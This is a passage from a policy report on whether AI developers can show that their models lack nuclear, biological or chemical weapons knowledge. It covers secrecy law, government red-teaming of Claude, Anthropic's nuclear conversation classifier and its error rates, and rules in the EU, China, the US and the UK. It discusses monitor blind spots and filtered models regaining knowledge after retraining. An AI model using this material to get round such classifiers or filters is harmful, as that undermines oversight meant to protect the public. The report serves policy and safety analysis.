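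In practice, officials do decide whether privately generated information is Restricted Data. A 1998 Department of Energy rule required the Secretary of Energy or the deputy to make that determination personally and in writing. According to Quist, the Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) at first called that case unique, then corrected itself after present and former classification officials recalled at least two others. The rule is hard to reconcile with the doctrine that such information is born secret, which implies that no official has to sign anything. A developer might argue that nothing its model writes is Restricted Data until the Secretary signs, but nobody has tested that argument.

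### What the Act punishes

The main offences are in the U.S. Code section *Communication of Restricted Data* and the section after it. The offences differ mostly in the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove.

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment and a fine of $100,000 |
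| Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe that someone will use it to do either | Ten years and a fine of $50,000 |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life imprisonment and a fine of $100,000 |

Attempts and conspiracies count too. The second row matters most for AI developers, because a company could commit that offence without intending any harm. The foreign nation that benefits does not have to be an enemy. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

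### Two cases from the 1970s

Magazines and companies have usually done what the government asked. In 1950, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Quist knew of only one private party that the government had taken to court for refusing.

In February 1979 an editor at *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

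In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin considered whether to block publication. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources for the article. The government conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. Judge Robert Warren agreed, and also found that some of the concepts were not public. He gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise what was relevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Warren doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, because that takes a large industrial base, but thought it could save a medium-sized country time. He weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly ruled against the magazine against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war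 if he wrongly ruled against the government. On 26 March, he issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily banned publication pending a full trial.

The trial never took place. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of the First Amendment, recounts how the secret came out. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that disclosed the secret. The government dropped its case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and the article appeared that November. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, so other judges can cite Warren's opinion but don't have to follow it.

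In the other well-known case, which never reached a court, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips wrote a paper in 1976 on the design of a crude atomic bomb. He worked from public documents and filled at least one gap with a guess. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who supervised the work, later thought the design was too sketchy to tell whether it would explode.

Accounts differ on what the government did next. Time magazine wrote that the paper "had to be classified", and some legal writing repeats this. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in Princeton's alumni magazine, doesn't mention classification and describes Phillips and Dyson taking the story to the press themselves. The historical evidence favours Lange's version. No federal agency seized the paper, and Dyson himself took it out of circulation. But the lack of an official decision doesn't show that the paper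 was unclassified. Under the born-secret doctrine, if it contained Restricted Data, that information was classified from the day Phillips finished the paper, whether or not any official ever read it.

### Does the Act cover AI models?

A language model can also combine scattered public facts, as Morland and Phillips did. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act may therefore apply to what models write. They see a high chance that a court would treat a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb as a communication of Restricted Data, even if every fact in them came from public text. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs.

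They also distinguish between open and closed models. If a developer publishes weights from which anyone can retrieve restricted information, the weights, or perhaps only the particular ones responsible, may have been born secret when training put the information there. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can block answers that contain the information, only those answers might be Restricted Data, not the model.

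This matches the practical difference between the two kinds of release, but it doesn't fit the doctrine well. A secret document locked in a safe is still secret, and by the same reasoning, a filter on a model's answers would affect whether the developer had disclosed anything, not whether the weights contained Restricted Data. Identifying the responsible weights would also be hard, because a fact usually depends on many neurons. And a court would have to decide what "retrieve" means when a model contains an answer that it almost never gives.

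Zhang and Henderson read Warren's opinion as taking the required state of mind, "reason to believe", almost for granted once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. On that reading, a developer's own warnings could count against it. Zhang and Henderson quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to serious risks from CBRN knowledge and hacking than a year earlier. But the District Court recorded that officials had told the editors, by telephone and in person, that publication would help other countries. A developer who had received no such warning would have a better defence than the magazine had, though one whose model had failed a government test would be in much the same position as the magazine.

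Zhang and Henderson's last argument concerns state legislation such as SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. It would have made developers liable if their models helped someone cause mass casualties with CBRN weapons. Under field preemption, federal law can displace all state law in a field that Congress has taken over. They think the Act may already do this for nuclear information, partly because it has no savings clause, which would expressly preserve state law.

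The case law gives states more latitude than this suggests. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not rule out punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though the federal government had taken over nuclear safety regulation. A state law that makes developers pay for a catastrophe looks more like those damages than like a rule about secrets. Even if the preemption argument succeeded, it would not affect a state law's provisions on chemical and biological weapons.

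No court has ruled on any of these points. It is unsettled whether a developer "communicates" what its model writes to a user, whether publishing weights discloses what someone might later extract from them, and how far the First Amendment protects a model's answers or its weights. The statute lists a "model" among the things that can incorporate Restricted Data, which must mean a physical model, because the word appears between "plan" and "instrument" in a text from the 1940s and 1950s.

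### Why an uncleared developer can't check

The main difficulty for a developer trying to keep Restricted Data out of its training text is that public text may still be restricted. Documents that the government has kept secret are less of a problem because they should not be on the web. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that publication alone did not settle whether information was restricted, and the doctrine applies whether or not anyone has marked the page as classified. The developer therefore couldn't tell from a web page whether its contents were restricted.

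The government can't solve this by publishing a list, since an exact list of the secrets would give them away. Even a list of public sources can reveal too much, and the Department of Energy classified the one the Argonne physicists made. The blocklist for a nuclear filter would pose a similar risk. Answering questions one at a time has the same drawback, because an official who says a passage is restricted also confirms that it is worth restricting.

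Testing is also hard, because a tester without a clearance can't reliably tell whether a model's confident answer about weapons design is correct or made up. The tester would also want to avoid receiving a correct answer, since it could itself be Restricted Data. This is a large part of why there is so little public evidence about models' nuclear knowledge.

A developer could avoid finding the boundary by removing far more than the law covers, such as all detailed nuclear physics and engineering. That would make the model worse for reactor engineers, doctors who use radioactive materials and people who work on arms control. The developer still couldn't show that the remaining text fell entirely outside the legal definition, or that the model couldn't infer some of what was missing. Only people with the right clearances could judge that, and everyone else would have to trust them.

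### Government testing behind closed doors

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the US nuclear stockpile, employs such people. In April 2024 its staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, deliberately trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in one before. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings, because the subject was too sensitive.

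This arrangement solves part of the problem, because the testers know the right answers and can tell whether the model gives them. But the results are secret, so they can reassure only the people allowed to read them. Outsiders don't know whether the models failed to help, helped a little or did something alarming, and they can't examine how hard the testers tried. Both models are also long out of date.

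The National Security Agency (NSA), a separate agency with a similar name, has since become involved in testing AI models. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in a new voluntary government programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA handles secrets every day and could be well placed to run classified tests, but a programme with unnamed participants gives the public no evidence about any particular model.

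### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA could speak more openly about the classifier they announced in August 2025. It works much like a spam filter, sorting conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and harmless ones.

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. The staff built a classifier from the list and ran it on several hundred artificial prompts they had generated. NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic revised the classifier, and they repeated the process. Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations.

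The method works around the verification problem because recognising a worrying question takes less secret knowledge than checking an answer. A question can reveal what someone wants to know without containing that information.

In the published test, the classifier labeled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2%, and flagged none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but Axios later corrected the error.

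These figures also show how the test was made up. With no false alarms, every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so

share of harmful prompts = overall error rate ÷ miss rate = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% = 73%.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts. If the final test used about 300, roughly 220 were harmful and only 80 benign. Finding no false alarms in 80 benign prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.7%, by the same calculation that limits a model's possible success rate after a run of failures.

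Harmful conversations are much rarer in real traffic than in the test, so false alarms can outnumber them, as they do with filters for training data. If ten of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were attempts to get help with a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them at the tested detection rate. If it also flagged 0.5% of the harmless conversations, someone would have to sort through about 500 false alarms.

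The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic thinks the classifier works well in use, and notes that it caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. But the red-teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, so their attempts were more like the artificial test than like those of a careful adversary. The company gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations.

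These numbers don't measure what Claude knows. The classifier reads the conversation, so it would flag the same questions even if the model had been trained on nothing about nuclear physics. Anthropic offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but like other monitoring, it works only for models that a company hosts.

### Is there anything to guard?

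Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that the classifier serves a purpose. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. The institute summarises Khlaaf's view that Anthropic's promise is both a magic trick and "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

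When Anthropic announced the classifier, it explained that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, that models are becoming more capable, and that it wanted to monitor for misuse as well as assess the risk. These reasons justify a precaution, but they don't answer Khlaaf's question of whether Claude had any dangerous information to reveal.

Khlaaf's premise is hard to establish because, for the reasons above, neither Anthropic nor an outside critic can be sure that Claude's training text contains no Restricted Data. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory paid three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources, and its experts apparently judged the result credible. The physicists had no more access to nuclear secrets than Khlaaf supposes Claude had, though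 they did have doctorates in physics and more than two years to work. Whether the models of 2025 could do anything comparable is a factual question that NNSA's testers probably came closest to answering, but their findings are not public.

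## What do laws and regulators now ask for?

None of the main AI laws, standards or agreements in the European Union, China, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a developer to prove that a model lacks CBRN knowledge. US law punishes people who disclose nuclear secrets, but it doesn't make developers show in advance that their models contain none.

Existing duties are of four kinds: excluding data, testing models, disclosing information and reporting incidents. Chinese guidance comes closest to requiring exclusion, because it tells developers to keep data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Binding Western laws let developers choose their safeguards.

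| Instrument | Legal force | Exclude data | Test | Disclose | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (these duties since August 2025) | Binding | Not required | Required | Mostly to the regulator | Required |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Voluntary | One option among several | Signatories must | Mostly to the regulator | Signatories must |
| China's safety framework (September 2024, revised September 2025) | Guidance | Recommended for weapons data | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
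| China's rules and standards for generative AI (2023 to 2025) | Binding in practice for public services | Required for illegal content | Required | To the regulator | Illegal content only |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Binding | Not required | By the developer's own published methods | Public | Required |
| New York's RAISE Act (due January 2027) | Binding | Not required | By the developer's own published methods | Public | Required |
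| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Not mentioned | Internal monitoring and an outside audit | To the company's board | Not mentioned |
| UK guidance (October 2023) | Voluntary | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company that puts such a model on the market has to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Publishing the weights does not exempt the company from these duties.

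A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, includes "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" among the systemic risks and gives lower barriers to developing weapons as an example. The articles that impose the duties don't mention weapons.

The EU AI Act requires model providers to keep technical documentation of where their training data came from and how they curated it, and it names filtering as an example of curation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this documentation. An auditor checking a claim that dangerous material was excluded from the training data would start with the same records.

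The public gets much less information. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must cover the main sources, including the most heavily used web domains, and describe in general terms how the provider removed illegal content. Most text about virology or toxic chemicals is legal, so a provider can complete the summary without disclosing whether it removed any of it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, mentions filtering only in the phrase "for quality and safety".

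The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it is hard to tell how much evidence on CBRN risk it will consider enough.

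The Commission has also contracted a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, to monitor how AI might widen access to CBRN threats (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will develop the biological evaluations. The AI Office could then compare a provider's results with those from tests it had commissioned itself.

### How the Code of Practice treats CBRN risk

The EU AI Act's duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, and a provider can meet the Act's requirements in other ways. Signing and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act.

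CBRN is one of four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must examine, whatever its model is like. The Code defines the risk as a model significantly lowering the barriers for people who want such weapons, or significantly increasing the harm they could do. A model may therefore know a great deal about pathogens and still pose an acceptable risk under the Code, if its safeguards are good enough. In this report's terms, the Code deals with inability and the safeguards around a model, and doesn't require absence.

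A signatory first writes a framework that sets out levels of risk and what it will do at each level. Before releasing a model, it works out scenarios for each risk, tests the model and estimates the danger. It then decides whether the danger is acceptable, using criteria that it chose and justified itself. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The signatory sends the AI Office the unredacted framework and, before release, a report on the model. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

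Filtering is one of the safeguards a signatory can choose. The law firm BCLP notes that the Code lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example safeguard, along with changing the model's behaviour and releasing it in stages. A signatory could leave its training data unfiltered and rely entirely on refusals and conversation monitoring without breaking the Code, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that those safeguards were enough.

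Under one of the Code's recitals, a provider may use a method simpler than the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. In principle, a developer that filters its training data could use this to reduce its work, if it had excellent evidence that its model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Small models might qualify, but a provider would struggle to rule out CBRN risk conclusively for a leading model, given that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer try to rule out that their models could help novices.

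The other recital encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more effort. This favours a careful filter over one that removes most of biology. But the recital sets no limit on how much useful knowledge a model may lose, the point on which Wei and O'Brien disagreed.

The Code also lists reviewing training data, for example for signs of tampering, as one way to gather information about a risk. A signatory could use such a review to look for hazardous documents, but that passage does not require it to.

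### How much discretion providers have

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and describe them to the AI Office.

As a result, their findings are hard to compare. One provider may measure its model against people with internet access and another against its own previous model, and they may present the results in different formats. GovAI also finds that evaluations have focused on the public version of a model. Trusted-access programmes, which offer selected users more than the public gets, have been evaluated less consistently, although they can change the risk considerably. The AI Office also has only limited information about what providers do when they discover a new biological risk, whether before or after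 release.

Five of GovAI's nine recommendations are priorities. Providers should:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they withstand attempts at misuse
- state which response will follow when a model reaches each capability threshold
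- report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks

The fourth recommendation would partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody outside Anthropic knew what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the expert threshold. The fifth would make claims of inability easier to compare. None of the five concerns training data, though the third could cover data filtering if a provider counted it among its safeguards. GovAI presents the recommendations as ways to meet the Code's general requirements, and some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. GovAI also belongs to the consortium that won the CBRN contract, so it is involved in how the EU evaluates these risks.

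### Biological models and modified models

The EU rules fit protein and genome models badly. Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that writes protein sequences may exceed that training threshold but generate none of these, so it would not normally count as general-purpose. Tech Policy Press calls this a contradiction, because the AI Act directs the experts who identify systemic risk to consider whether a model works with biological sequences.

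The largest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ calculations to train, which is ten times the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model but a tenth of the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the second threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if it counts as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds the Act's wording ambiguous and concludes that it would be desirable for ESM3's provider to have the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. ESM3's developers chose to exclude viral sequences from the public version, but it is unclear whether EU law would have required them to do anything about the risk.

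A similar gap affects people who retrain someone else's model. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. When Maiwald and colleagues restored the missing virus knowledge to their largest protein model, they used at most about 0.4% of the original computing. Someone with bad intentions would ignore the duties anyway, but a well-meaning laboratory could publish a filtered model with the hazardous knowledge put back and have no duty to assess the result.

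### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework has the most direct wording on excluding data from training. A national committee on cybersecurity standards published it in September 2024. It recommends that developers select training data strictly and leave out sensitive data from high-risk fields, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It doesn't define "sensitive", set an acceptable error rate or explain how developers would show they had followed the advice.

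Version 2.0, which the committee published in September 2025, treats losing control of knowledge about these weapons as a separate risk. It warns that training data cover the basic theory behind such weapons, and that a model able to retrieve further documents could help extremists acquire the rest. Removing the most sensitive documents would therefore not fully address the risk.

The rules with more force are about other content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow interim measures. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its model. The measures don't apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a developer that only publishes weights might not be covered.

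Officials rely on technical standards in the assessment. The most important is a national standard that took effect in November 2025, based on an early 2024 document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The national standard is formally only recommended, but a company that ignored it would have trouble registering.

The 2024 document sets a numerical test for training data, which no Western rule does. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. People must then read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the assembled data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software, such as keyword searches and classifiers, must also check at least 10% of all the data, and 98% of that must be acceptable.

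These limits are far too loose to detect weapons knowledge. In the earlier example, 0.1% of 400 million documents are hazardous, so if the developer had not filtered them at all, all 400,000 hazardous documents would remain.

| Check | Items checked | Failures allowed | Hazardous items expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 4,000 | 160 | 4 |
| By software | 40 million | 800,000 | 40,000 |

The unfiltered dataset would pass both checks easily, unless it also contained a lot of other forbidden material. After filtering, 20,000 hazardous documents remained, and the human readers would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one.

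The checks were not designed to test for CBRN knowledge. An annex lists 31 risks, most of them concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. It has no separate entry for CBRN knowledge, though instructions for making a weapon could fall under its entries on terrorism or national security. The document also advises companies to watch for long-term risks, including the use of models to make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for these risks.

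Companies must also test their finished models. One test draws on a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should decline, and the model must decline at least 95% of those it is asked. This test doesn't measure what the model knows.

Even so, the Chinese approach shows that a government can require companies to sample their training data and can set a pass mark. To apply it to weapons knowledge, regulators would need to define the forbidden material, require a much larger sample and set a much lower limit.

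### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

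The definition of catastrophic risk covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if that assistance could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exception resembles O'Brien and colleagues' argument that a model adds little when a person could find the same material with a search engine. Because of the exception, a company need not treat its model's knowledge of published science as a catastrophic risk in itself. It is less clear whether the exception covers help with combining or applying that science.

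California's SB 53 forbids a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. A company that announced that its model had no dangerous biological knowledge would therefore need some basis for saying so. The law does not require companies to filter training data or to withhold models above a set level of capability.

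Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include actual harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. Companies would not normally have to report that a test found weapon-making knowledge in a model.

California's AB 2013, also in effect since January 2026, covers training data more directly. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer that removed weapons-related text would presumably have to mention it, but one sentence might be enough.

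New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter, and would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from CBRN weapons. That prohibition was as close as either state came to requiring a company to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and replaced much of the bill with California's approach. The amended law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

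### Federal testing

President Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government how those models performed in adversarial tests. It also called for evaluations of whether AI could make it easier to develop CBRN threats, as Chan and colleagues note. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

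The remaining US testing is voluntary. In 2024 the Biden administration told the US AI Safety Institute to test whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the Department of Energy, as Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* describes. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among its priorities. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a release. Like the EU, it has hired SecureBio to develop biological evaluations.

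In the summer of 2026, the White House added a wider scheme that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, in return for protection of their intellectual property (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Thirty days is a short time to show that a model cannot give dangerous help, though it is longer than the 18 days SecureBio spent evaluating GPT-6.2 Astra.

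### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding.

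Each company commits to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and so will an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

Monitoring under the accord should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, though the word "like" suggests it may not be complete. The commitments don't cover what companies put in their training data.

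*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the first deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those safeguards into effect within the company, and try to convene the board committee |

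The auditors have a start date but, as Stan points out, no deadline. Their task is also narrow, because they will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what each control is intended to do. If a control is a classifier that blocks questions about weapons, an auditor can confirm that it works without finding out whether the model contains dangerous knowledge. An auditor could examine a claim that dangerous material was filtered out of the training data only if the company had made filtering one of its controls and opened its records.

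The minimum standards could change this, since the companies have not yet settled what the standards will contain. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the signing that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

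### Bills in Congress

Some federal bills would go further than the accord. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme. The department could ask for a model's weights and training data, which would let it look for hazardous material in both. The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, from the same year, refers to CBRN weapons but would require the Department of Homeland Security, not developers, to report on how terrorists use AI.

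The bill most closely aimed at CBRN dates from December 2024, when a group of senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a federal office to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before release. The bill expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended, and bills from the current Congress will expire in January 2027 unless they pass first.

### The United Kingdom

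The United Kingdom has relied on research and voluntary cooperation. In October 2023, before hosting the first international summit on AI safety, the government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a voluntary guide to good practice for developers. One of the nine areas it covers is controlling and auditing training data to find and remove material likely to increase a model's dangerous capabilities. The guide is one of the clearest official statements in favour of filtering.

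At a second summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below thresholds that the companies set themselves. Neither government can fine a company for exceeding its thresholds.

The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on serious crime and national security, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. The institute tests leading models and has contributed to much of the research on filtering, including *Deep Ignorance* and the controlled experiment on protein models. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate on the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of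 2025. The institute relies on developers for access and has no statutory power to demand their training data or delay a release.

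## Should proof of absence be required or left to developers?

Existing laws mostly let developers choose their safeguards, and people disagree about whether the laws should. Few people in this debate discuss proof of absence specifically. Most argue about compulsory safeguards in general or restrictions on open-weight models, often with hacking in mind, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to biology.

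Nobody can yet prove that a model's parameters do not hold dangerous knowledge. A mandate could therefore only require weaker evidence, such as records of what the developer left out of the training data, or tests showing that the model gives little help even after retraining.

### The case for a mandate

Filtering its training data may hurt a developer by making its model less useful to scientists. If the developer doesn't filter and someone uses the model to start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have been its customers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the risks of AI models are foreseeable and that the law should make companies reduce them to an acceptable level. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the government's voluntary reviews permanent and compulsory. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center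 for Health Security, wants the public to know that the most powerful models are under review for national security risks, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

Legal liability could shift some of the cost back to developers without a new regulator. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that complying with federal rules should not in itself shield a company from claims under state law. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and investigators might never find out which model an attacker had used.

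Developers also can't take back an open-weight model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test of AI agents on biological tasks, gives this as a reason for special care with open weights. Microsoft published a letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it in July 2026, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and EleutherAI, the group behind *Deep Ignorance*.

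Supporters of open models argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in open models. This argument is stronger for hacking, where a defender can use a model to find and repair a software flaw, than for biology, where a defender may need months to make and distribute a vaccine. It is also mainly an argument against banning open models, and a developer can filter a model's training data and still publish the weights.

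Voluntary filtering is also hard to compare between companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release weights. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-authored the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, points out in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which biological data are risky, so some developers guess. A common reporting format and official guidance would help without requiring anyone to filter.

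Restraint may put companies at a competitive disadvantage. The Belfer Center at Harvard University describes companies' voluntary safety frameworks as "vulnerable to competitive pressure". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one example, a platform for biologists that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

A common rule would make caution less of a commercial disadvantage, but only among the companies it covers. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, noted that if other capable countries did not restrict open weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. The policy essay *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that the best open-weight models are Chinese. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the US market and using that condition as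 leverage in talks with China. This would give foreign companies a reason to comply, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a model published elsewhere.

### The case for leaving it to developers

O'Brien and colleagues, who produced some of the strongest evidence for filtering, write that there is "not yet a robust science" of managing the risks of open-weight models. In the University of Oxford's press release, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, co-author Stephen Casper says the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But retraining had raised the filtered models' scores on questions about proxy knowledge. A legislator who relied on the press release might require filtering and expect more protection than it provides.

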